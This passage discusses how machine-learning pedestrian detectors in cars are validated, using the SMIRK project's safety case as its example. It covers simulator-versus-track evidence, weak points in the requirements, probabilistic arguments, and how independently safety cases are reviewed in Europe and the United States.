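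Researchers have compared synthetic images with real ones mainly as training material, as George and colleagues did with their generated night scenes. Such experiments measure how useful the images are for training, not whether a detector's miss rate on synthetic people matches its rate on real ones. Gu and colleagues matched their synthetic crossings to real street videos, which tests the patterns of movement but not the realism of the images.

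SMIRK has not been compared with real braking tests. Borg and colleagues also report from earlier work that very similar scenarios can give considerably different results in different simulators, and they recommend comparing simulations with physical tests. One way would be to rebuild a set of track tests in a simulator, with the same car, dummy and lighting, and compare each run. If a simulator reproduced the Honda Accord's failure to react to high-visibility clothing in AAA's night tests, its results for such clothing would deserve some trust. Until such comparisons are made, the absence of failures in simulation is weak evidence of safety, though any failure is a good reason to investigate.

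### When a safety case is complete but wrong

Critics can object that a safety case may have evidence under every claim and still reach a false conclusion. SMIRK's case illustrates the problem. The team took its 93% requirement from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that the system could meet it, rather than deriving it from the number of people a car may acceptably hit. The five-image requirement has two versions, and the result of 2.3% meets the 3% limit in one but fails the 1% limit in the other. The team's log of known errors lists distant children and partly hidden people but not the road worker.

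Assigning probabilities to the argument does not solve this. Valeo tried Dempster–Shafer theory, which combines degrees of belief from separate pieces of evidence, on a simplified argument about robustness. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) warns that engineers should treat a probability calculated this way as a claim or an upper bound. Good training data, resistance to noise and a low miss rate in tests make a detector more credible, but together they do not logically imply that it will detect the next pedestrian.

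The best reply is that writing the argument down makes its errors easier to find. Anyone can find the problems in SMIRK's safety case because the team published the requirements next to the results, and no one could have found them from a test score alone. Developers can also correct a safety case when drivers complain or a crash reveals a situation they had overlooked.

This reply holds only if someone independent can read the safety case. SMIRK's industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what, even though the system will never control a real car. Carmakers have stronger reasons to keep their arguments private. In Europe, an approval authority reviews the manufacturer's explanation of how its system avoids false braking. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and no outside reviewer has to approve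 a safety case before a car goes on sale.
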